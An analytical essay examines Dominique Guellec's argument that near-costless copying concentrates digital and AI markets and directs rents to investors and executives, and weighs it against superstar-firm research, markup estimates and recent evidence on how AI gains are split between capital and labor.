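# Dominique Guellec's argument that digital and AI markets concentrate rents and market power

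## How Guellec gets from costless copying to concentrated markets

Dominique Guellec is a French economist and statistician who works on innovation, patents and economic growth. In texts from 2017 onward, he argued that the low cost of copying software and data affects how income is distributed. Because copying costs almost nothing, a firm with the best digital product can supply a whole market, often the world market. A few firms end up making most of the sales, which economists call market concentration. The rest of the argument depends on this step from low copying costs to concentration. The dominant firms earn market rents, which are returns above what it takes to keep capital or labor in its present use, and these rents go mainly to investors and top executives.

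Guellec joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1995. According to *Dominique Guellec*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, he was chief economist of the European Patent Office in 2004 and 2005 and headed the OECD's Science and Technology Policy Division. He later became scientific adviser at the Observatoire des sciences et techniques in Paris.

Guellec first made the argument with his OECD colleague Caroline Paunov in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Guellec and Paunov (2017), *Digital Innovation and the Distribution of Income*. He returned to it in a talk at the École de Paris du management in April 2018, Guellec (2018), *Les politiques d'innovation face à la digitalisation*; in a policy paper with Paunov, the OECD's *Innovation Policies in the Digital Age* (2018); and in an interview with EPFL, the Swiss technical university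 in Lausanne, *Innovation Policy and Digitalization* (2019). Guellec (2021), a single-author chapter with the same title as the 2017 paper, repeats most of that paper without the policy discussion.

### Ideas without a carrier

Economists have long called knowledge non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. As Guellec puts it, two people can discuss the same idea, but they cannot eat the same apple. For most of history this property had limited effect, because an idea needed a physical carrier. A publisher had to print and ship each book, and a new engine design reached drivers only inside a car that somebody had built, transported and sold. The cost of the idea itself was spread over more copies, but each copy still added costs for materials such as paper or steel. This added cost of supplying one more unit or one more user is called the marginal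 cost.

Computers and the internet removed the need for a physical carrier, since anyone with a connection can download a finished program from a website. Guellec calls the result digital non-rivalry, meaning that any number of people can use software and data, once made, at almost no extra cost. In the Paris talk, he granted that marginal cost rarely falls quite to zero, if only because data centers consume energy.

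Suppose a program costs 100 million dollars to develop and nothing to copy. With 1 million users the cost is 100 dollars per user; with 50 million it is 2 dollars. A small rival that spent the same on development cannot come near the large firm's price. In the chapter Guellec describes unit cost as falling linearly with sales, which is not quite right, and the slip has some consequence. Cost falls in inverse proportion, so going from 1 to 2 million users saves 50 dollars per user, while going from 49 to 50 million saves four cents. Scale is a crushing advantage over a tiny competitor and a modest one over a competitor half one's size. On cost alone, several large firms could live side by side so long as their products differ enough to spare them a price war. (With identical products and a marginal cost of zero, a price war would end with nobody recovering the 100 million.)

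To explain why markets narrow from a few firms to one or two, Guellec draws on the American economist Sherwin Rosen, who in 1981 explained why the most successful athletes and entertainers earn so much more than conventional models predict. The example in the talk is Luciano Pavarotti. A listener has limited time for opera and will probably spend it on the singer whom most opera lovers prefer. Recordings let listeners do this instead of settling for the local tenor. In such a winner-take-all market, the best offer captures most sales even if it is only slightly better. Transport costs and local habits used to protect firms that were good but not the best, and digital distribution removes much of that protection.

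How concentrated a market becomes depends partly on whether buyers agree on which product is best. In the OECD paper, Guellec and Paunov distinguish markets where products differ in quality, which tend to concentrate, from markets where tastes differ, which can support many smaller sellers. Even the second kind may concentrate if one firm can cheaply produce versions for every taste, as is often possible with software.

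The argument also applies to firms that sell nothing digital. Guellec repeatedly uses the phrase "scale without mass", which comes from Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007), *Scale without Mass*, a study of how companies copy their own methods. In one case, the US pharmacy chain CVS found that 17 percent of prescriptions had problems at the insurance check. The company moved the check to when customers drop off their prescriptions, wrote the new sequence into its software, and had it running in more than 4,000 pharmacies within a year. Guellec extends the phrase to firms with enormous reach and very few staff, such as WhatsApp, which had 70 employees when Facebook bought it for 22 billion dollars in 2014.

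The economist Shane Greenstein, the study's discussant, disliked the label. In *Comments on Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Sorell, Zhu*, he objected that a firm has to standardize its installations, train people and give up other options before it can copy anything, and that none of this is free. The objection also applies to Guellec's argument, but less strongly, because it matters for pharmacies and hardly at all for a messaging app.

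### What keeps the winner in place

A firm that wins customers with a better product could lose them to a better one a year later. Guellec therefore gives many reasons why winners keep their market power, which is the ability to hold price above marginal cost without losing customers.

The first factor is network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. People join a social network because their friends are on it, and sellers use an online auction because the bidders are there. In search engines the effect is indirect, since users attract advertisers, whose money pays for improvements that attract more users. Customers who also cannot take their contacts or files with them may not switch to a better product. Large firms can also promote technical standards that make switching harder.

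A service with many users also collects more data, which helps it improve faster and attract more users. Reputation favors established firms too, especially when a product is too complex for buyers to judge and they fall back on a known brand. Limited attention also helps them, because learning a new service takes time. In the talk, Guellec remarked that people use Google without stopping to test other search engines. In the EPFL interview, he argued that skilled workers produce more when they work together, and that large firms and large cities therefore get more out of data that everyone can access.

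Finally, an established firm can buy the challenger, as Google did with YouTube and Facebook did with Instagram and WhatsApp. Guellec says large drug companies take over most of the successful start-ups in biotechnology. Such a purchase both gives the buyer a new product and removes a possible competitor. He also sees a benefit, since a large firm can bring a good invention to far more people than the start-up could. He gives examples but no count to support his claim that incumbents take over most successful start-ups.

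Not all of these barriers follow from digital non-rivalry, and data is the clearest case. If data costs nothing to share, every firm could in principle use the same data. It becomes a barrier only when its owner keeps others out. Guellec and Paunov accept this in the OECD paper, where they attribute most obstacles to data access to law or business strategy. In the talk, Guellec gave the example of the tire maker Michelin, whose head feared that handing its data to Amazon would be the first step toward becoming Amazon's subcontractor. Likewise, any rival could give away a firm's software if copyright and secrecy did not prevent it. Cheap copying therefore produces concentration only when firms can exclude others, and their ability to do so varies a good deal from one market to the next.

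### Cheap entry, and a model of it

The same technology makes it easier to start a firm. Writing software takes less capital than building a factory. New firms can rent computing power from cloud services instead of buying it, use open-source tools for free, and reach customers through platforms. Guellec told his Paris audience that a potter near Limoges who used to depend on passing tourists can now sell to Hong Kong through Amazon. But Amazon itself has no comparable competitor. Platforms tend toward monopoly in their own market while making many other markets easier to enter.

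Easier entry should speed up creative destruction, the displacement of existing products and firms by new ones. Displacement is also harsher in a winner-take-all market, because a slightly better product can take the whole market. Guellec considers this compatible with concentration. Firms in such markets compete on new products and hardly on price, so the leader can charge what it likes until another firm displaces it. This turnover depends on challengers staying independent long enough to win, and Guellec concedes that the purchase of start-ups works against it.

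An appendix to the chapter contains a small model of how cheaper launches affect innovation. A firm spends R on research and F on setting up production and marketing. Each unit costs d to supply and sells at price p. The firm innovates only if it expects to sell more than

V° = (R + F)/(p − d)

units. Take R at 10 million dollars, F at 20 million, a price of 10 dollars and a unit cost of 6. The threshold is 30 million divided by 4, or 7.5 million units. If digital distribution cuts F to 1 million and d to zero, it drops to 1.1 million.

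The model also covers a firm that splits one innovation into two smaller releases. Research costs the same in total, but the firm pays F twice. In return it reaches the market earlier and sells V′ extra units. Splitting pays if

F < (p − d)V′.

The early release has to bring in more than 5 million extra sales at the old costs, and more than 100,000 at the new ones. This is a good explanation of why software is updated often while car models change at long intervals. Guellec does not take frequent updates as evidence of faster technical progress, since each update may be trivial.

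The model does not derive concentration, and it contains no rival firm. The extra sales V′ are assumed to come from "stealing customers from competitors", but those competitors never cut a price or bring out a release of their own. The price stays at 10 dollars even when the cost of supplying a unit falls to zero. If anything, the lower threshold suggests less concentration, because a market of 12 million units has room for one such product at the old costs and ten at the new.

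Brynjolfsson and colleagues do derive concentration from copying, in a model with two firms that each have a branch in every city. The branch with the lower cost undercuts the other and takes all the customers in its city. When branches use their own methods, each firm wins some cities by chance, and the two share the country more or less evenly. When a firm can copy its best method exactly to every branch, one of the two has the lower cost everywhere and wins every city. The Herfindahl index, which measures concentration as the sum of firms' squared market shares, then rises from about one half to one. Each period brings new methods, so the leader can also lose every city at once, and turnover rises along with concentration, though concentration rises only above a certain level of IT use. This is very close to the tournament that Guellec describes. But the model assumes two firms, so it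 cannot show whether cheap entry would bring in a third. The firms also copy an internal method that the rival cannot imitate, so here too the concentration depends in large part on exclusion.

### The evidence on concentration and turnover

Guellec's main statistical support comes from the same study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 61 US industries from 1987 to 2004, using the accounts of listed firms. They measured turbulence by how much firms' sales ranks changed from year to year, and concentration by the growth of the Herfindahl index. They found solid evidence that turbulence was higher in industries that used more information technology, and that the gap widened after 1996.

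The result on concentration is much weaker. Over the whole period, concentration did not grow faster in IT-intensive industries than in others. After 1996 it grew faster than before in most industries, but a significant shift tied to IT appears only when the researchers weight industries by employment. In those estimates, one unit more of IT intensity went with growth in the sales index that was 1.85 percentage points a year slower before the break and about 0.2 points faster after it, a shift of 2.07 points. Concentration had been growing more slowly in IT-intensive industries than elsewhere, and then grew at about the same rate. This is a more modest finding than the study's own summary, in which IT-intensive industries "became more concentrated than non IT-intensive industries after 1996".

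Greenstein also objected that the data left out private companies, that the stock market bubble of the late 1990s distorted every measure based on firms' market value, and that the study did not directly measure the copying of business methods. He found the results on sales ranks intriguing but thought that uneven gains from many kinds of IT project explained them better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not determine which way causation ran.

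Later work supports Guellec's first link better than any evidence he had in 2017. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* uses US Census records on about 5,000 firms and finds that investment in IT raises both sales and market concentration, with smaller and less certain effects on employment. The statistical tests suggest that the relation is causal. Sales growing faster than staff is literally "scale without mass".

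His other figures are harder to interpret. Among US listed companies outside finance, the return on invested capital of the top performers rose from under 30 percent in the early 1990s to 100 percent in 2014, while the median barely moved. This would fit a winner-take-all economy, but roughly the same pattern would appear if company accounts failed to count software and research as capital, because profit would then be divided by too small a base. Guellec cites estimates that published US statistics missed more than 3 trillion dollars of such capital. The return figures also exclude goodwill, the premium that firms pay when they buy other firms, which makes companies that grow by acquisition look more profitable.

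Guellec takes his market shares from the 2012 US Economic Census. The top four business-to-business electronic marketplaces held 34 percent of sales in their category, while the top four firms in wholesale trade held 5.6 percent. But these marketplaces are a narrow part of wholesale trade, and a broad sector nearly always looks less concentrated than its parts. Suppose wholesale consisted of twenty equal trades, each with four equal leaders that together held 34 percent, and no firm was active in more than one trade. The top four firms overall would then have 1.7 percent. Most people also wouldn't call a market winner-take-all if its top four firms shared 34 percent of sales.

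Guellec also reports that the revenue of the 100 largest American companies rose from 33 percent of GDP in 1994 to 46 percent in 2013. But GDP counts value added, not revenue. A retailer that buys goods for 90 dollars and sells them for 100 adds 100 dollars to its revenue and 10 to GDP. Longer supply chains or more sales abroad can therefore raise the ratio without any change in market shares at home. Guellec acknowledges that national statistics cannot capture a global firm's market share.

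On risk, the chapter shows that share prices became more volatile in the 1990s and stayed so. It also shows that internet, computer and biotechnology stocks had betas above 1 in 2008–12, while food and tobacco stocks had betas below 1. Beta measures how strongly a stock moves with the market. When one listed firm displaces another, one firm's gain and the other's loss largely cancel in the index, so a high beta is poor evidence of creative destruction, and the changes in sales ranks are much better evidence.

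### How sure Guellec is

In both the working paper and the chapter, Guellec states that the forces pushing toward concentration "have prevailed". The 2018 texts are more cautious. In the OECD paper, he and Paunov write that the balance "varies over time and sectors", and they allow for a split outcome in which a few giants coexist with a long tail of small producers while middle-sized firms are squeezed. In the talk, Guellec said it was not obvious which tendency would win. He noted that IBM had given way to Microsoft and Microsoft to Google, and said that newcomers might still displace the leaders, or that market power might already be too entrenched. In the EPFL interview a year later, he said that economic policy could tip the balance either way. His material supports only the cautious version, because the evidence on concentration was thin when he wrote.

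In the chapter, digital innovation increases creative destruction, but in the talk it reduces it. The OECD paper resolves most of this apparent contradiction, because the reduction there concerns a company's destruction of its own products, while the chapter is about rivals displacing one another. A carmaker that launches a new model loses sales of the old one and may hold back for that reason. A software firm that releases an update improves what its customers already have, so it has no such reason to hold back.

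The two effects affect each other, though. A firm that hesitates to undercut its own product leaves an opening for a newcomer with no old product to protect. If constant updating removes that hesitation, challengers lose one way of overtaking incumbents, which should reduce the turnover that Guellec expects from cheap entry. He does not pursue this point in any of the five texts.

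## Who receives the rents: investors, executives and workers

Guellec describes two ways market structure affects incomes. First, a firm with market power earns a market rent, which its investors, executives and workers divide according to their bargaining power. Second, unstable market shares make it riskier to invest in a firm or run one, so investors demand a higher average return (a risk premium) and executives ask for higher pay.

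The difference between a risk premium and a market rent matters when judging whether the resulting inequality is a problem. Investors would take their money elsewhere without a risk premium, so Guellec says that high returns in digital markets are not necessarily excessive.

Guellec's argument implies that people with the same skills will be paid differently depending on which firm employs them. A programmer at the firm that wins its market should earn more than an equally good programmer at the firm that comes second. Most research on technology and pay has focused instead on the tasks that machines take over and the skills they make more valuable. On that view, accounting software lowers the pay of bookkeepers and raises that of financial analysts, whichever firm they work for.

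### Shareholders, executives and employees

Shareholders own whatever remains after the firm has paid everyone else. The labor market largely sets wages, so when profit doubles, most of the increase goes to the owners. Some of the increase reaches employees, because firms may pay above the market rate to keep staff motivated. People with high incomes own most of the capital, so higher profits widen inequality. Guellec cites US figures for 2000–2014, when capital income per adult grew by 2.2 percent a year and labor income by 0.1 percent.

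He also notes that US corporate profits rose while interest rates fell, and argues that without rents, profits would have fallen too. But a higher risk premium would produce the same gap without any rents, and he argues in the same chapter that risk has risen.

The argument that high rewards compensate for risk is also weaker for shareholders than for founders, venture capitalists and executives. Standard finance theory predicts a premium only for risk that investors cannot spread by holding many companies, and Guellec mentions that many investors diversify. Founders and venture capitalists have much of their money in a few firms.

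An executive's good and bad decisions average out over the years in a stable market, but in a winner-take-all market a slightly better or worse decision can win or lose most of the customers. Firms therefore bid heavily for managers who seem slightly better, as in Rosen's account of star athletes and entertainers. Boards also find it hard to observe how able or diligent a manager is, so they pay in shares and options. Pay other than salary rose from slightly more than half of US executive pay in 1992 to more than three quarters in 2014.

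Executives paid like this share the firm's risk and can ask to be compensated for it. Their jobs are also less secure. In IT-related services, more than one in five top executives left each year between 2000 and 2013, though some probably left for better offers. The same sector employed 24 percent of the best-paid 1 percent of executives in 2000–2014 but made 11 percent of sales. Finance and insurance employed 25 percent and made 19 percent of sales, so high executive pay is not limited to digital industries.

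Key employees can claim part of the rent if the firm's success depends on them. US software firms with large potential gains from innovation pay their star programmers more than other software firms do. In the United Kingdom, the pay gap between high-skilled workers and everyone else grows with employer size, while the gap between medium-skilled and low-skilled workers does not. Guellec reads this as rent sharing because technology should affect skilled pay in the same way at large and small firms. But in his Paris talk he said that data goes to the firms best able to use it. If those are the large firms, their skilled workers may earn more simply because they produce more.

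Average employees are easier to replace, and their work is easier to monitor. Many also no longer work directly for the winning firm. From the early 1990s, German companies outsourced catering, cleaning, security and logistics, partly to avoid sharing rents with these workers. A cleaner employed by a contractor has little claim on the client company's profits.

### The regressions on US listed firms

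Guellec's main test of the two channels comes from an unpublished 2017 manuscript by Bas, Paunov and Rodriguez-Montemayor on US listed firms from 1992 to 2013. They measured concentration as the top 5 percent of firms' share of industry sales, and risk as the average volatility of the industry's stock market values. They estimated how a firm's profits and pay changed in the year after its industry became more concentrated or more volatile. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

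| Outcome | Concentration | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | 0.181 (0.103) | 0.024 (0.018) |
| Profits relative to wages | 0.202 (0.150) | 0.118 (0.031) |
| Profits relative to executive pay | −0.253 (0.222) | −0.102 (0.036) |
| Executive pay | 0.474 (0.165) | 0.103 (0.021) |
| Executives' fixed wages | −0.067 (0.099) | −0.006 (0.012) |

Concentration has only a weak link to profits and no significant link to the profit-to-wage ratio. Volatility has a clear link to that ratio. On these figures the risk channel has better support than the concentration channel, except for executive pay, which rises with both. Executives' fixed wages do not rise, so the increase comes from bonuses, shares and options. Average wages at the firms do not rise with either measure. (Few listed firms disclose their wage bills, so the wage ratio rests on about 10,000 observations, against almost 45,000 for profits.)

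Part of the link between volatility and executive pay may come from how pay is measured. Total pay normally includes options at an estimated value, and the standard formulas give a higher value when the share price is more volatile. An executive who received the same number of options would therefore appear to earn more in a more volatile industry.

The ranking of the two channels also depends on the measures. A draft that Guellec and Paunov wrote for a conference in early 2017 measures concentration with the Herfindahl index and creative destruction with changes in firms' sales ranks. Its results are nearly the reverse of the chapter's. Concentration is linked to profits (0.333, standard error 0.112) and to the profit-to-wage ratio (0.477, standard error 0.216), and creative destruction is linked to neither. The chapter's evidence for the risk channel therefore relies on share prices, which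 measure creative destruction less directly than sales ranks do. In both versions, executives earn more in concentrated industries and average wages do not rise.

Bas and Paunov (2023) reported similar results in the published successor to this work, *Do US top executives benefit from market concentration?* They found higher executive pay and higher returns to investors in more concentrated markets, but no increase in the average worker's wage. The link with executive pay was stronger in industries that rely on information technology or research, as Guellec would expect. Large firms generally pay executives more than small ones, but in highly concentrated markets they pay relatively less. This fits his argument less well, because if executives simply took a share of the winner's rent, the largest firms in those markets should pay the most.

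In *Manager Pay Inequality and Market Power*, Bao, De Loecker and Eeckhout (2026) estimate that market power accounted for 45.2 percent of managers' pay at US listed firms from 1994 to 2019, and firm size for the rest. For the top managers in 2019, they attribute 80.3 percent to market power. The estimates come from a model in which a good manager makes a firm more productive. The firm uses part of the gain to sell more and keeps the rest as a higher markup (the ratio of price to marginal cost).

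This supports Guellec's conclusion more than his mechanism. In the model, firms bid for talent in a competitive labor market, so market power raises pay even if managers have no special bargaining position. The main model also leaves out risk and incentive pay. The exact percentages depend on these assumptions, but the model accounts for 65.6 percent of observed pay without being fitted to pay data.

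### Labor shares and top incomes

Guellec also reports a regression on the labor share, the part of value added that goes to workers, in 27 OECD countries from 1995 to 2011. A rise in a country's patenting is associated with a fall in the labor share in industries where many firms hold patents, relative to industries where few do. The coefficient is −0.064, with a standard error of 0.027.

According to the chapter, this means that when patenting doubles, the labor share falls by 6.4 percent more in the most patent-intensive industries than in the least. Both variables are in logarithms, so the exact figure is

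1 − 2^(−0.064) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4.3 percent. A labor share of 60 percent would fall by about 2.6 points more.

The result is evidence about patents, and only indirectly about digital markets. The chapter describes the sample as 16 manufacturing industries, but its appendix lists 15 industries, including construction, transport and trade. Neither version includes software or online platforms. Patents also give their owners a legal right to exclude rivals, so patent protection could produce a negative coefficient even if low copying costs played no role. The same regression has a larger negative coefficient, −0.324, for the growth of finance in industries with much intangible capital, which suggests a competing explanation.

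Guellec connects profits with inequality by correlating yearly profit growth with income growth in the United States between 1992 and 2014. For the top 1 percent, the correlation is 0.48 with median profits and 0.51 with average profits. For the middle 40 percent, it is 0.12 and 0.24. With only about twenty annual observations, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.75, and one of 0.12 with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.5. The gap between the two groups was about a third smaller in the 2017 draft. Stock market booms also raise top incomes and tend to coincide with high profits, so even a precise correlation would not show that rents caused the inequality.

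### Data, skills and social mobility

In the talk and the EPFL interview, Guellec gave another reason why digitalization widens inequality, one that does not depend on market power. Data moves freely, but it is worth more to those with the skills to use it, and those skills stay with particular people, firms and cities. Suppose two firms each earn 10 million dollars a year, and a public database then adds 1 million to the earnings of one and 5 million to those of the other. The database has opened a gap of 4 million dollars between them, even though both had the same access to it.

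In the talk, Guellec said that Paris had gained far more from cheap communication than the Larzac, a rural plateau in southern France. He recalled a prediction from the 1990s that it would end the dominance of cities, since people could analyze data equally well in either place. He made the same point about retail, saying that even if Amazon opened all its data, Walmart and Carrefour could not use it as well as Amazon does. Public research institutes have a similar problem hiring AI experts, since they cannot match what Google pays.

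This is a version of the skills view that the chapter sets aside, and the two arguments can have opposite implications. If a dominant firm had to share its data, its rent should fall, but the people best able to use the data would gain most.

Guellec also sees a force working against inequality. New people become rich when new firms displace old ones, so easier entry may raise social mobility. He cites research by Philippe Aghion and others that found more upward mobility in US states with more innovation. Among the 400 richest Americans, the share who had not grown up wealthy also rose from the early 1980s. But the share with a college education rose too, from 77 percent in 1982 to 87 percent in 2011, and movement among 400 people is weak evidence of mobility in the rest of the country. A child born in the 1980s to parents in the poorest fifth of Americans had a 7.5 percent chance of reaching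 the richest fifth.

### Who has gained from AI so far

Johnston and Makridis (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence on how capital and labor divide the gains. Their working paper, which they described in ProMarket, uses administrative data on more than 95 percent of US employers from 2017 to 2024 to compare sectors by their exposure to generative AI. Output, employment and wages grew strongly in the more exposed sectors. Workers received about 29 cents of each dollar of output growth attributed to AI, and capital received the rest. The workers' share went mainly to people in jobs that use AI, not in jobs that it replaces.

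For comparison, Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) puts employees' wages and benefits at 51.4 percent of US gross domestic income, down from 58 percent in 1980. If an industry with a labor share of 51 percent grows by 10 percent and workers get 29 percent of the increase, its labor share drops to 49 percent. Workers and owners can both gain while the owners' share rises, as Guellec predicts.

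The study also supports his point about bargaining, because capital's share was larger in states where employees could not easily change jobs. It is less clear that this share is a market rent, since it also has to pay for the computers and software behind the growth. The gains began well before the public had heard of ChatGPT, so some may reflect other trends in the same sectors.

Evidence from Denmark suggests that wages respond even less. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarizes a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that combined surveys on chatbot use with administrative records for workers in exposed occupations. Many workers used chatbots and saved time, but their hours and earnings did not measurably change. Only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gains reached wages. This share is not directly comparable with the 29 cents, which refers to the growth of whole sectors and not to time saved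 by individual workers. *Beliefs about Bots* also reports that employers expect financial benefits from automation but do not expect to share them proportionally with staff.

Wages can rise even when the labor share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation raised output enough to offset labor's smaller share of it. Their proof assumes perfect competition and constant returns to scale, but Guellec starts from the premise that neither holds in digital and AI markets.

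Market power can also reduce how much workers gain from having skills that complement AI. In a model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), these workers earn the most when AI suppliers compete, less when a monopolist's profits are partially taxed, and the least under an unregulated monopoly, where the supplier can keep more of the gain.

Evidence on how AI affects people with different skills fits Guellec's second argument less well. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports a workplace study in which less experienced and lower-skilled workers improved most with AI, while highly skilled workers gained a little speed and sometimes lost some quality. Among freelancers, strong past performance did not protect against harm from AI, and some of the best may have suffered disproportionately. AI can narrow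 gaps that raw data would widen when it supplies the skill as well as the information.

AI use is more common among people who are already well off. Bailey (2026), in *Who Benefits From AI?*, cites US Census data showing that 77 percent of adults in households earning at least 150,000 dollars had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42 percent in households earning under 25,000 dollars. Employers' plans also favor technical workers over clerical ones. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies planned bigger cuts in routine clerical jobs, and smaller companies planned bigger increases in technical jobs.

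None of these figures include what consumers gain from free services. In the interview, Guellec pointed out that national accounts largely miss free products such as search engines, because nobody pays for them directly. A chatbot that answers a medical question for free adds little to measured output, so the 29 cents is a share of a total that excludes much of this benefit. In the talk, he said he could no longer do without Google's search engine, and that it was often hard to tell how much of Google's income came from creating value and how much from capturing it.

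## How the argument compares with research on superstar firms

In 2017, the year of Guellec's working paper, David Autor of MIT and four co-authors circulated a working paper with a similar explanation for the fall in workers' share of income. Guellec cites it to support his argument. The full version is *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020). Superstar firms are highly productive firms that gain a large market share and pay workers a small part of their value added. In both accounts sales move to a few firms, but Autor's model starts from tougher competition and Guellec's from low copying costs.

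### The superstar-firm model

In the model, a firm's labor share depends on its markup:

labor share = α / markup

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more labor. A firm that sells far above marginal cost therefore pays a smaller share of its value added in wages. The most productive firms charge less than their rivals, but their costs are lower by even more, so their markups are higher.

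Suppose α is 0.72 and two firms each produce half of an industry's value added. The ordinary firm has a markup of 1.2 and a labor share of 60 percent, while the superstar has a markup of 1.8 and a labor share of 40 percent. The industry's labor share is 50 percent. Then price comparison websites make it easier to switch to the better supplier, and the superstar's part of the industry grows to 80 percent. The industry's labor share falls to

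0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 percent,

although neither firm's labor share has changed.

Tougher competition also forces both firms to cut their markups, say to 1.16 and 1.71. Their labor shares each rise by 2 points, to 62 and 42 percent, but the industry's labor share falls by 4 points, to 46 percent. The industry's average markup still rises, from 1.5 to 1.6.

With other numbers, the industry's labor share could have risen. In the full model, it falls only if productivity is more unequal across firms than in a Pareto distribution, which economists usually assume. With an exact Pareto distribution, the two effects cancel. Competition can therefore lower the labor share in theory, but data are needed to tell whether it did.

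### Evidence from the US Economic Census

Autor and colleagues used census records for 676 industries in six sectors that account for about 80 percent of US employment. The records cover 1982 to 2012, or 1992 to 2012 for finance and for utilities and transport. These records are a much better basis than the data on listed companies behind most of Guellec's figures.

Sales became more concentrated in all six sectors. Over an average five-year period, the top four firms' share of an industry's sales rose by 2.3 percentage points in retail and 1.0 point in manufacturing. Employment became concentrated more slowly than sales, which fits "scale without mass". The labor share fell most where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, a one-point rise in the top 20 firms' share of sales was associated with a 0.23-point fall in payroll's share of value added. Across the sectors, the link was almost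 twice as strong in high-tech industries, as Guellec would expect.

Payroll's share of value added in manufacturing fell by 16.1 points over the 30 years. Shifts of value added among surviving firms account for 13.2 of these points, and the average change inside surviving firms for 2.9. The effects of firms entering and leaving cancel out. When labor costs include benefits such as health insurance, the average surviving firm's labor share hardly fell.

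But this average gives small and large firms equal weight. When Autor and colleagues used methods that give large firms more weight, they found that the largest firms' labor shares also fell as concentration rose. Their formal model does not predict this, because tougher competition should lower every firm's markup. The finding fits Guellec's account better, since the winning firms in his account gain pricing power.

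The results are also less striking outside manufacturing. The census lacks value added for those sectors, so the comparison uses payroll relative to sales. That ratio fell by 0.9 percentage points in retail, from around 11 percent, barely changed in wholesale and services, and rose by 3.3 points in finance. Reallocation lowered the ratio in all four sectors, but increases at the average firm offset most or all of the effect.

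By one estimate, rising concentration explains about half of the fall in payroll relative to sales in sectors outside finance. In manufacturing alone, by the same method, it explains only a tenth of the fall over the whole period and about a third of the fall after 1997. Autor and colleagues call these estimates "highly speculative".

### Where Guellec and Autor disagree

In Guellec's argument, firms hardly compete on price, whereas in Autor and colleagues' formal model, customers become more sensitive to price and quality. They disagree less than this suggests, because Autor and colleagues accept that network effects or cheaper software could move sales to the leading firms in the same way. In an earlier version of their model, all firms have the same markup but need some overhead staff whatever their size. A large firm spreads the cost of these staff over more sales and so has a lower labor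 share. This is very close to Guellec's argument about scale, but it doesn't require an increase in market power.

The two accounts also differ in how they explain high profits. If superstars win because they are efficient, industries that become more concentrated should also become more productive. Autor and colleagues found that they did, but the correlations are small. The top four firms' share of sales has a correlation of 0.13 with growth in value added per worker and 0.06 with growth in total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital, energy and materials. The positive correlations are evidence against the idea that concentration comes only from barriers to entry, but they do not rule out rents, since an efficient firm can also overcharge.

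Their patent data fit Guellec's account somewhat better. Concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points in industries where the share of a patent's citations that arrive within five years dropped by 10 points. Rivals in those industries seem to have been learning from the leaders more slowly. Digital non-rivalry alone would predict the opposite, so the finding supports the view that concentration depends on firms' ability to exclude others.

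Risk is central to Guellec's argument but has almost no role in Autor's. Guellec expects leading firms to lose their position more often, but his evidence on sales ranks ends in the mid-2000s. Among the 500 largest listed US firms, the share that had already been in the group five years earlier rose from 66 percent in 2000 to 82 percent in 2015. This is some evidence against the risk channel, although it does not measure turnover within each industry. If leaders have become safer, their high returns are harder to explain as a risk premium and more likely to be market rents.

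The superstar research also measures a different outcome, the labor share. Census payroll includes executives' salaries, so moving 5 million dollars from ordinary staff to executives increases inequality but leaves the labor share unchanged. If the 5 million came out of profit instead, the labor share would rise. The superstar research therefore provides little evidence about Guellec's claim that executives capture rents. The evidence for that claim comes from separate work on executive pay.

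It also gives little support to Guellec's view that platforms extend their power from one market to the next. In 1982, the largest firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries on average. By 2012, the number had fallen below 9, though Amazon is an exception.

### Markups and profit shares

Guellec also cites the 2017 version of De Loecker and Eeckhout's *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, in which the average US markup rose from 18 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 67 percent. Markups in that version tended to be higher at smaller firms, which fits poorly with his argument that the winning firms collect rents. In the published paper, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), the average rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median markup did not change, so the increase came from a minority of firms with very high markups and from sales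 moving toward them.

Marginal cost does not appear in company accounts, so these economists estimate the markup as

markup = θ × sales / cost of goods sold,

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm spends 1 percent more on direct inputs. With sales of 100, direct costs of 70 and a θ of 0.85, the markup is 1.21.

For digital products, a high markup is weak evidence of rents. A program that cost 100 million dollars to write and sells to 50 million people at 2 dollars each makes no profit, yet its markup is infinite if copies cost nothing to make. Profit after all costs is a better test of Guellec's argument. De Loecker and colleagues found that this profit rose from about 1 percent of sales in 1980 to 8 percent in 2016, even though overhead grew from 15 to 21 percent of total costs.

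Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) have since identified a serious problem with the markup estimates. In a comment on the paper, they found that its code dropped 27 percent of the observations, which was not disclosed in the article. Most of the difference comes from companies that do not report selling and administrative expenses separately, such as Ford and UPS. When these companies are included and financial firms are excluded, the average markup rises only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. Financial firms distort the average because their interest income counts as sales while their interest costs usually do not count as direct costs. By this method, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130 percent in 2016.

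De Loecker and his co-authors replied that outliers in the pharmaceutical industry drove the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole industry and got much the same pattern, which seems to answer the objection. In their corrected data, markups within firms fell on average, while sales still moved to firms with high markups. This is what Autor's model predicts. Guellec's argument also holds in a weaker form, because it requires high markups only at the winning firms, and the highest markups rose, though only about half as much as in the original paper.

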